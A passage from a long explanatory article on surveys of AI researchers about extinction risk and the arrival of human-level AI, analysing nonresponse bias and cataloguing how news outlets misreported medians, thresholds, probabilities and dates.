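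The table applies the formula to the 2023 results. "Worried" means giving an answer at or above the threshold in that row. The last column covers the possibility that worried people were less likely to respond.

| Question and threshold | Reported share | If the worried were 1.5 times as likely to respond | If the worried were twice as likely | If the others were 1.5 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
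| Long-run impact, 5% or more | 58% | 48% | 41% | 67% |
| Long-run impact, 10% or more | 38% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| General version, 10% or more | 47% | 37% | 31% | 57% |
| Loss-of-control version, 10% or more | 51% | 41% | 34% | 61% |
| Hundred-year version, 10% or more | 41% | 32% | 26% | 51% |

A moderate bias could therefore mean that the true share is about a third rather than nearly half, but it could not easily mean that hardly anyone is worried. For the true share on the general version to be 10%, worried researchers would have to be eight times as likely to respond as the others. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 71% of worried researchers would have to take the survey, compared with 9% of everyone else.

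### Did the invitation attract worried researchers?

Grace's team never measured r directly, but it has several pieces of evidence about it, mostly from 2023.

The invitation didn't mention risk, so most recipients had no reason to think they were volunteering for a survey about extinction. Some could have guessed, because the invitation named members of the team and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys. By October 2023, the 2022 results had also appeared in *The New York Times* and *TIME*.

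Grace replies in her FAQ for AI Impacts that the 2016 survey had the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome, even though hardly anyone had heard of her organization then. The 2023 survey also added four venues, which reduced the proportion of people who might have seen the survey before, but the answers on existential risk stayed similar. The organization's fame is therefore unlikely to explain the high answers. Some people who were generally uneasy about AI could still have been more willing to take a survey on its future, in 2016 as much as in 2023.

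Her trial of different invitations in 2022 is weaker evidence. She varied the logos and affiliations, which included Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group known for its warnings about extinction. All the logo combinations got response rates of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment. Also, a logo that attracted some worried researchers and put off as many skeptics would make the answers gloomier without changing the response rate.

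Recipients could also leave after seeing the questions. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey answered nothing. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Even if they all left because the idea seemed absurd, counting them as answers below 10% would lower the share of answers at or above 10% on the long-run question from 38% to about 32%.

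The $50 payment gave people a reason to take part that was unrelated to their opinions. The team tested it on two pilot groups of about 1,000 people each, and the group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate than the group that wasn't. Payment should make interest in the topic matter less to who responds, but it can also skew the sample toward people with lower incomes, since $50 means more to a graduate student than to an engineer at a large technology company.

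### How respondents differed from non-respondents

To see which groups were underrepresented, the team looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

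Some of these gaps are larger than the one that would eliminate the 58% majority. They distort the results only if the groups also hold different opinions, and the differences the team found were mostly small. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median on the extinction-or-disempowerment questions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about one in ten of those invited. Even if the share of women answering 10% or more were 20 points lower than the share of men, weighting women's answers correctly would change the total by less than one point. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America, so more answers from Asia would probably have made the results more alarming.

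Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the fact-check), told Scientific American that she had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people who get less email. The citation figures support her suspicion about who responded, but highly cited respondents were about as worried as respondents overall. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their current field, so a survey with more veterans might have found somewhat less concern.

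This comparison can detect distortion from sex, region, employer or rank, but not from opinion itself, because public records don't show whether a professor fears extinction or finds the idea ridiculous.

### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

The best evidence about opinion comes from a question about how much people had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer one would expect from people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe. That puts a rough limit on how much such people could have inflated the results. If everyone who chose that answer also answered 10% or more on the general version, removing them would lower the share who did so from 47% to 41%.

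Grace also looked at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it, so this is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median.

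It is weaker evidence for the popular claim, which is about the share of researchers who answered 10% or more. Two groups can have the same median while one has many more high answers. Grace and colleagues compare high answers on the long-run question. In their table, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of people who had thought little. But another table in the same appendix gives the first group's median as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Neither critics nor defenders should rely on that comparison until the team resolves the contradiction.

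Removing enthusiasts from the sample also can't add any skeptics who refused to take part. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 of the tens of thousands used it. Two of them objected to the effects they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. She takes this as a hint that opinion might account for something like 10% of refusals. She thinks that unlikely, and says the effect would be small even then.

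Her arithmetic is sound. If a tenth of the people who ignored the 2023 survey did so because they dismissed the risk, and the other non-respondents had the same views as respondents, the share who answered 10% or more on the general version would fall from 47% to 43%, and the majority on the long-run question would fall from 58% to 53%. But the one-tenth figure is weak because it comes from a dozen volunteers. If the true figure were about 16%, there would no longer be a majority on the long-run question.

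Grace also argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, more of those who started the survey should have quit when they reached those questions. Very few did in 2023, although by then they were only minutes away from being able to collect $50.

To test this directly, Grace suggests offering some researchers much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the people who respond only for a large sum gave the same answers as other respondents, r would be close to 1, but if they were much less worried, the published shares would have to be lowered. A cheaper check would be to compare early answers with those that came only after several reminders, which helped raise the response rate from 8% or 9% to about 17% in 2022. People who answered late are probably more like those who never answered, so a clear difference between early and late answers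 would suggest that the people who never answered hold different views too.

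## How did news outlets report the 2023 survey and later ones?

The 2023 results became news within hours of AI Impacts' press release on January 4, 2024, whereas the 2022 results had reached most people through campaigners' talks and essays, months after Grace's team posted them. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) was online before eleven that morning. Most headlines that week gave a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and most of the mistakes came from rewording that claim.

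### The press release

The press release's headline gave a median 5% chance of "human extinction" and left out the other outcomes that the questions covered. Harris and Tegmark had made the same omission the year before, but this time it came from the organization that ran the survey. The headline did include the word "median", which many reporters then dropped.

AI Impacts was more careful in a blog summary of the same results. It gave the median answer as "5% or more", described the outcome as "human extinction or similar", and added that between a third and a half of participants had answered at least 10%.

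"5% or more" describes even the median answer better, because the median was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the loss-of-control version. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace adds that the median was already 5% on the hundred-year version, and that the risk over all time can't be lower than the risk within the next century.

### Leaving out "at least"

Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority of researchers thought there was "a 5% chance" of an existential threat. Grace's team had found that 58% of respondents gave *at least* a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. By omitting "at least", Semafor presented the minimum for this group as its estimate.

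| Chance of an extremely bad outcome (2023, long-run question) | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | about 28% |
| 25% or more | about 10% |

Only the people in the second row gave an answer close to Semafor's figure. About two thirds of the majority gave at least double that figure.

Semafor's next sentence also understated the result by reporting that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". Anyone who put the chance at 1% would also agree that it could, so 58% is a minimum for that claim.

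A news story that OODA Loop excerpted also left out "at least". It reported that almost 58% of researchers saw "a 5 per cent chance" of human extinction or other extremely bad outcomes, though it did keep the full range of outcomes. Breezy Scroll repeated the error, changing "researchers" to "scholars", "chance" to "risk" and "extremely bad" to "severely negative". Both pages carry the same two-sentence comment from Grace, so Breezy Scroll's writer was probably rewording the news story and not the paper.

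In that comment, Grace says the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more telling than the exact percentage. If she is right, the useful finding is how many respondents put the risk at 5% or higher, so writers who omit "at least" leave out the most important part.

### One number for everybody

"Researchers say there's a 5% chance" also makes it sound as if thousands of people agreed on an answer. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* went furthest, attributing the 5% to "over 1,500 different artificial intelligence researchers". That count probably comes from the 58% who gave at least 5%, which is about 1,560 of the 2,704 people who answered the long-run question. The article leaves out the other 1,100 or so, who all gave less than 5%.

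IT Brew (2024) made a different mistake with the same number. It opened with "Phew" and told readers that the experts' "average estimate" of the risk of human extinction from future AI advances was only 5%. That figure was the median, which a statistician may call a kind of average, but most readers will think of the arithmetic mean. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times as high, on the general version of the question, which IT Brew's wording resembles. The relief in the opening depends on using the lower of these two figures, and IT Brew did not tell readers it had done so.

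### Matching the number to the wrong question

Gizmodo reported in *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* that the survey found a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That describes the question about loss of control, for which the median answer was 10%, twice the figure Gizmodo gave. The median was 5% for the other three questions, none of which mentions control.

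The mix-up is understandable, because the narrower question unexpectedly had the higher median. But Gizmodo also printed a chart of the answers and wrote in the caption that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance to extinction through inability to control AI. Of the researchers who answered that version of the question, 51% did.

The Washington Examiner kept "5% or greater" but tied it to "superintelligence", a word it used in its headline and explained as AI becoming smarter than humans. The word is a little too strong, since many people use it for something far beyond the high-level machine intelligence that the long-run question assumes. But the Examiner did tell readers that the estimate depends on AI first overtaking people, a condition of the long-run question that Semafor, Gizmodo and IT Brew all left out. Its readers would therefore get a better idea of what the 58% had answered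 than readers of the other three.

### Mistaking a probability for a number of people

Some of the survey's percentages were probabilities that researchers gave, and others were the shares of researchers who gave certain probabilities. Reporters mistook each kind for the other. Decrypt, a site that covers cryptocurrency and technology, wrote that about 5% of researchers were worried, when 5% was the median probability they gave. Semafor made the same mistake in the September 2025 story that it later corrected.

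Two hypothetical groups of 100 researchers show the difference. In the first, everyone gives extinction a 5% chance, and the median is 5%. In the second, five people are certain of extinction and the other 95 rule it out. Here 5% of the researchers expect extinction, but the median is 0%. The mean is 5% in both groups, so someone who hears only "5%" can't tell whether every researcher sees a small risk or a few are certain of extinction.

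Decrypt's version cannot be right, because a median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more. On the long-run question, 58% did, more than ten times the figure in Decrypt's story.

TechXplore, another technology news site, erred in the opposite direction by reporting the range from 38% to 51% as the sentiment that we will all die. Those are the shares of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad, and someone who answers 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen. Only about one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more, so even fewer must have thought it more likely than not.

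The paper's abstract is easy to misreport because it puts a share of respondents and a probability in the same sentence. Grace and colleagues wrote that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave "at least a 10% chance" to outcomes as bad as extinction. A writer who shortens the sentence by dropping the 10% ends up claiming that up to half of AI researchers expect the end of humanity.

### The optimists in the majority

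Most of the headlines left out that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Gizmodo reported this in its article, but then wrote that roughly half of these optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. In the paper, 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome *at least a 5%* chance. The share who gave it any chance above zero must be at least as high, and is probably much higher.

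The two majorities overlap more than readers of the headlines would guess. On balance, 68.3% of respondents were optimistic, and 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about 33% of all respondents did both. In total, 58% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. More than half of the researchers behind the alarming headlines therefore expected AI to turn out well on balance.

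Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good, 59% also gave at least a 5% chance to an *extremely good* outcome. IFLScience was one of the few outlets to report this, quoting the survey team's conclusion that "most people put some weight on both" extremes. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers* was entirely about the lack of consensus. The paper's abstract similarly presents the answers as a sign of "substantial uncertainty".

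A 5% chance of losing everything is arguably news even if the other 95% is wonderful. That is a good reason for an article to lead with the risk, but a weaker reason to omit the optimism altogether, because readers will then imagine that researchers are gloomy, when the survey found them divided and mostly hopeful.

DailyAI, a news site, reported the 10% range accurately but drew the unclear conclusion that AI risks "are not deemed to have reached a critical mass yet". None of the survey's questions were about a critical mass, and it is unclear what answers would have shown one.

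### What accurate reports looked like

TIME reported the main result correctly, writing that a majority of respondents thought AI posed "an at least 5% chance" of human extinction "or similarly severe outcomes". The usual headline version leaves out "at least" and "or similarly severe outcomes", and these omissions are two of the most common errors described above. TIME's sentence is also accurate for all four questions, because the median answer to each was at least 5%.

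TIME's article also mentioned that the survey asked about 11 other harmful scenarios over the next 30 years, such as rulers using AI to control their populations. Questions about extinction were a small part of the questionnaire. More than half of respondents thought six of the scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, and Gizmodo reported that more than 80% thought so about the spread of false information.

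Researchers who reused the survey have generally restated it more carefully than reporters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard University to a slightly altered form of the survey's general question. It gives the original wording in full, along with the median answer of 5%, the mean of 16.2% and the number of respondents. The Harvard audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper lists several likely reasons for the gap rather than treating the higher figure as a correction of the AI researchers. The first is that people who attend an event on AI risk have chosen to be there, and the others include the changed wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

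### "Only 3% worry"

Coverage of the next large survey made researchers look less worried than they may be. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reported on the University College London survey, in which more than 4,000 researchers were asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Three percent named existential risk. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), presented those 3 percent as the only researchers who worry about it at all.

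When people can name only one worry and may name anything they like, every answer gets a low percentage. According to the same post, the most common answers were malicious use at 11%, general misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and job losses at 7%. More than 80% of AI researchers had called misinformation a serious concern in 2023, so a low percentage on this question doesn't show that few researchers are worried.

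The categories may also hide some of the concern about catastrophe. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a deadly virus might well write "malicious use" and could also give a high number on Grace's general version, which includes that scenario.

Intelligibberish added that the respondents were "the people actually building the systems", but the team had questioned researchers in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries. Harari and his co-authors had made a similar mistake about Grace's respondents, but here the mistake makes the lack of a warning sound like reassurance from insiders.

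The survey team is partly to blame, as AI Impacts was. In the headline of its own article, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answered "Our survey suggests not". The survey supports only the narrower claim that few researchers put existential risk first. It doesn't show how many put it second, or how likely they think it is.

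### The 2024 results

AI Impacts has also published the long-overdue results of Grace's 2024 survey. Its home page presents them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the headline continues "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no probability, so it has no median for reporters to misreport, but "unsafe" could refer to anything from extinction to deepfakes.

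It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents the same page lists for the 2023 survey. A journalist who copies the phrase will repeat the source's error, as many did with "human extinction" in January 2024. Any story that still presents the 2023 answers as the latest in the series is now one survey out of date.

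### Slowing or stopping AI

The most recent story of this kind, by Sandle in Digital Journal on November 7, 2026, covered a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The headline described them as sounding the alarm over "self-improving systems and catastrophic risk".

The headline and summary omit the name of the survey team, the number of people questioned and the response rate. They also merge two quite different policies, slowing down and stopping. The summary would be true if 50% of respondents wanted to slow down and 4% wanted to stop, or if the figures were 24% and 30%, though the second result would be far more dramatic. Wanting to slow down also doesn't show what a researcher fears. They might want schools and employers to have more time to adjust, and not expect a catastrophe.

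Sandle's summary presents the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". Earlier surveys contradict the "no longer". In 2023, about 35% of Grace's respondents preferred slower progress, as The Decoder reported at the time, but only about one in ten had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if everyone in that tenth wanted slower progress, most of the respondents who wanted it had not thought a great deal about those effects.

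Opinion may well have shifted, given how far AI has advanced since 2023, but the questions behind the 35% and the new "more than half" were too different to measure by how much. Grace's team asked what speed of progress would be best for humanity's future, with answers from much slower to much faster. About 27% chose the current speed and 35% chose slower, which leaves roughly 38% for faster. (The Decoder gave about 35% for both sides, which doesn't add up to 100% with the 27%.) About three times as many respondents wanted much faster progress (15.6%) as wanted much slower progress.

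In April 2025, Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey that used a third wording, asking whether developers should build AI as quickly as possible. Four in ten researchers were against this and 29% were in favor. A researcher who was content with the current speed throughout could have been among those four in ten. She would have counted as favoring neither a slower nor a faster pace in 2023, and would not be among the "more than half" in November 2026.

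## Do headlines about when AI will match humans report the surveys correctly?

Headlines about when AI will match humans usually give one date, but each survey produced two. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. Most reports used the earlier date, and some presented the 50% chance as a certainty.

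### Two dates for what sounds like one event

The two milestones have almost the same definition. High-level machine intelligence is reached when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor when they can do the same for every *occupation*. Both concern feasibility, not adoption, so surgery would count as automated once machines could meet that standard, even if every hospital still employed human surgeons.

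The dates below come from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

(The 2022 tasks date was 2059 when the team first published it. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning moved it by a year.)

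The occupations date was 69 years later than the tasks date in the 2023 survey and 104 years later in the 2022 survey. The two dates should be close together, because a machine that can do every task in a surgeon's working day better than the surgeon can presumably do the surgeon's job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. They point out that only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and that the occupations question came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was computing and mathematics, which includes their own work. Thinking of a job that seems very hard to automate may well lead people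 to give a later date for all jobs.

An article that gives only 2047 leaves out half of the result, though 2047 may be the better estimate. The team also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 years for occupations. But reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is far short of building machines that can do everything.

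### Beating humans at everything by 2060

The 2016 results reached the press after Grace and four co-authors posted *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* in May 2017. It became one of the most widely discussed papers of the year. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, it ranked 16th on a list by Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, and the BBC, *Newsweek* and *The Economist* were among the outlets that covered it.

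Most of the headlines used the tasks date, 45 years after the survey. Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* left out that 2060 was the date for a 50 percent chance, though the article gave the probability in its first sentence. The British radio station LBC (2017) told its audience without qualification that in less than 50 years AI "will be able to beat humans at everything we do". A 50 percent chance by 2061 means an equal chance that it takes longer or never happens.

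Some writers applied the survey's date for tasks to jobs. InsideHook reported a 50 percent probability that machines would outperform people "in nearly every job within 45 years", but the survey's date for every job was 122 years away. The World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017) similarly said that AI was "slated to take over" millions of jobs in the next 50 years.

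That phrase also presents an estimate of what machines could do as a forecast of how they will be used. Digital Journal did the same when it forecast that robots would perform most surgery by 2053. The respondents had estimated when machines *could* do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply. They were not asked about patients, regulators or hospital budgets, which might delay the change by decades.

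One of the few headlines to give both dates appeared on a futurist's website. *Experts* (Griffin, 2017) reported that AI would outperform people at every task by 2060 and "take all jobs by 2140". This headline also omits that the dates are for a 50% chance and implies that AI will actually be adopted, but readers can at least see that the survey gave two very different answers.

The missing 50% misled critics as well as enthusiasts. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a post on a Utrecht University blog, took from *New Scientist* that researchers predict AI will outperform humans on every task around 2060, and disagreed because some tasks would always remain. Many respondents may have shared that doubt, since half of their combined probability was on a later date or on never. (The blogger's examples of what computers of the current kind would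 never do included understanding mathematics.)

Two outlets also wrongly reported that one of the forecasts had already failed. InsideHook and Robotics Law Journal (2017) both said that the experts had expected AI to beat humans at the board game Go in about 2027, when Google's DeepMind had already done it. The survey asked when AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. According to the question, DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo's earlier victory therefore didn't refute the forecast. Both outlets also dated the predictions to 2015, a year too early, so they may have copied the same earlier story.

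### The 13-year shift

In January 2024, the news was that the date by which AI would have a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. VentureBeat's headline, *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, used the date for tasks and included the 50% probability. The article gave the dates for both tasks and occupations, and reported that the first had moved by 13 years and the second by 48. AI Impacts summarized the change as a drop of "1-5 decades", which covers both questions but is too vague for a headline.

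The shift from 2022 to 2023 was real. The venues that the team added in 2023 don't explain it, because researchers from those venues gave a tasks date only about three months different from that of the NeurIPS and ICML researchers. But the shift is a poor guide to the longer trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the tasks date moved by one year and the occupations date moved 26 years further into the future. On both questions, the 10% dates were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016. Forecasts for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that the team had asked about since 2016 had also moved later. A journalist who wrote in 2024 that researchers kept bringing their forecasts forward would have been right about the change from 2022 to 2023 but mostly wrong about the period from 2016 to 2022.

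### Asking for a year or for a probability

Even the date for tasks, 2047, depends on how the team asked for it. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave the probability for each. The first group's answers put a 50% chance at 17 years (2040), and the second group's put it at 34 years (2057). The published date combines the two groups with equal weight.

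The effect appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) tabulated for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years from the survey, while those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Respondents were randomly assigned a wording, so the two groups should have had about the same opinions.

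Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate. Comparisons between surveys are safer than the dates themselves, since each survey used the same mixture of wordings. Even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 result of 37 years, which combined both wordings.

### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fits a smooth curve based on the gamma distribution to these points to estimate that person's probability for every year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

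Suppose three researchers give high-level machine intelligence a 5%, 45% and 100% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 is taken as the group's date, although one researcher thinks it very unlikely by then and another is certain of it. The real survey answers were about as spread out as these.

Averaging the years directly would be worse, because some respondents answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. This made the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

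Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with other methods to see how much these choices matter. The gamma curve can pass exactly through only two of a person's three points, and it fitted some people's answers badly. When he replaced it with curves that pass through all three, the combined results hardly changed.

Replacing the average with the median made a larger difference, mainly to the early and late parts of the forecast. On occupations, one large group gave a probability near zero for 2100 and another gave a probability near 100%. If a fifth of respondents stay at zero, the average can never rise above 80%, but the median passes 80% as soon as half of the respondents do.

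He also pooled the tasks and occupations answers, with equal weight for each question, to produce a single date.

| Adamczewski's results for 2023 | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the occupations question gave 2110, six years earlier than the published date of 2116. The pooled date of 2073 is 26 years later than the 2047 date in most headlines. Most of that difference comes from including the occupations answers, since his other changes barely moved the 50% date for either question.

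Adamczewski argues for pooling because readers who see two dates will choose the one they prefer. Academic authors were as selective as the headline writers. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2024 preprint and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the tasks date, one gave both, and none gave only the occupations date.

His pooled date of 2073 hides the contradiction between the two sets of answers, which is good evidence that AI researchers have no settled view of the date. He has only moderate confidence in pooling, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average. His advice to publish a range is easier to accept. He suggests writing that researchers see a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and adding how much they disagree. The middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

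### Old forecasts as current opinion

A correctly reported date can still mislead if the survey is old. In 2023 Grace's team asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by 2050. It gave the same chance within 22 years for routinely proving theorems that top journals would publish.

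On November 20, 2026, three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem from 1859. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reported that two organizations that maintain Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also mentions that OpenAI announced in September that an AI model had helped it solve another of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

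The survey's milestone was stricter than "with AI", because the machine had to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Alpöge had guided the search for the Riemann proof. Even so, hardly any researcher would now say it will take until 2050 for the milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached.

A much newer forecast is almost as outdated. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann proof met that description a year later. Anyone who quotes the 60% as expert opinion today misleads readers, because the event has already happened.

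The 2047 date comes from answers given in October 2023 and could be misused in the same way. A reader who takes it as current may think there are two decades left to prepare. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, though those forecasters are different people answering a different question. There is no clear sign that news stories in 2026 have presented 2047 as researchers' current view. Sandle's summary of the November 2026 survey, for example, gives no date for human-level AI.

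The 2023 forecasts seem especially dated on automating AI research. Respondents expected their own occupation to be fully automated after 2050, later than surgery and later than the solution of a Millennium Prize problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says those companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories chose to sign and are not a sample of researchers, and a company can automate much of its research before machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. But the statement says automation may be close, whereas the combined 2023 forecast put full automation of the occupation more than 25 years away.

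## Which figures credited to AI experts come from other people?

Some of the alarming percentages in news about AI and extinction come from polls of chief executives or the public, and others are one person's estimate. Journalists seldom credit the polls to AI experts outright, and there is no clear example of them doing so with the best-known poll of executives or the main polls of the public. They have more often exaggerated how many experts hold an opinion. Several outlets reported a survey of one specialty as if it covered researchers or scientists in general, and others described a few Anthropic employees as "AI researchers".

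### The chief executives

In June 2023, 42% of the chief executives in a Yale poll said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Egan reported the result for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. The 119 respondents were attending a virtual summit held by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale. They included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, along with leaders of drug, media and manufacturing companies. Some knew the technology business well, but they did not need to know about AI to take part. Sonnenfeld described the group as a cross-section of business.

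Most of the executives, 58% or about 69 people, weren't worried and said AI could never destroy humanity. The 42% combines the 34% (about 40 people) who said it could do so in ten years with the 8% (about 10 people) who said five years. These shares add up to 100%, so an executive who thought it could happen in thirty years apparently had to choose between "ten years" and "never".

A separate question produced the same two percentages the other way round, so a writer who looks up "42%" will find it attached to two opposite opinions. On that question, 42% said that people were overstating the potential catastrophe, and 58% said they were not. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 16% of them said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe was not overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind or answered quickly.

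Some outlets correctly attributed the result to CEOs but misreported it. Gizmodo's headline, *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity*, changed "could" to "will". In *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade*, The Express Tribune reported 42% as 42 people, when the actual number was about 50, and called them the "vast majority" of chief executives.

A June article about Yann LeCun by Fortune (2023) comes closest to a misattribution. It introduced the poll with a line about the fears of business leaders, technologists and AI experts, but then described the respondents correctly and gave the 58%, so it would mislead only a hurried reader. CNN's story also placed the poll beside warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

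The executives' 42% is easy to mistake for a figure from AI researchers, because Grace and colleagues later reported that 38% to 51% of AI authors gave a probability of at least 10%. But most of those authors answered questions with no deadline. The executives gave no probability, so the 42% could include some who thought the chance was one in a thousand.

### The language researchers

The claim that a third of researchers fear a "nuclear-level catastrophe" does come from AI researchers, but only from those who work on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed them in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022).

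The team advertised the survey in May and June 2022 on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and 480 people completed it. The published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two ACL papers in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that condition. Because the team mostly relied on volunteers, the sample leans toward people its advertising reached. Twitter brought in 37% of respondents, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members.

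The team asked respondents whether they agreed that it is "plausible" that, within this century, AI's decisions could lead to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and were instructed to choose a weak answer if they leaned even slightly to one side. Of those who chose one of these four answers, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. Up to a fifth of respondents may have given some other answer, such as that the question was ill-posed, so the 36% represents about 94 to 118 people.

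"Plausible" is much weaker than "probable". An engineer who puts the chance of a dam bursting this century at 2% might call that plausible, but she would call it probable only if she thought it more likely than not. An all-out nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, so the 36% is not an estimate of extinction.

Respondents did not see the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which comes from a short label that Michael's team gave the question in their paper. In April 2023, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, copied the team's labels into its charts. It reported that "only 36%" of the researchers feel that AI decisions could cause such a catastrophe, leaving out the words "plausible" and "this century" before most journalists saw the result. The review credited "a group of American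 researchers" and cited the paper, but it gave the number of respondents as 480 without explaining that the percentages came from 327 of them.

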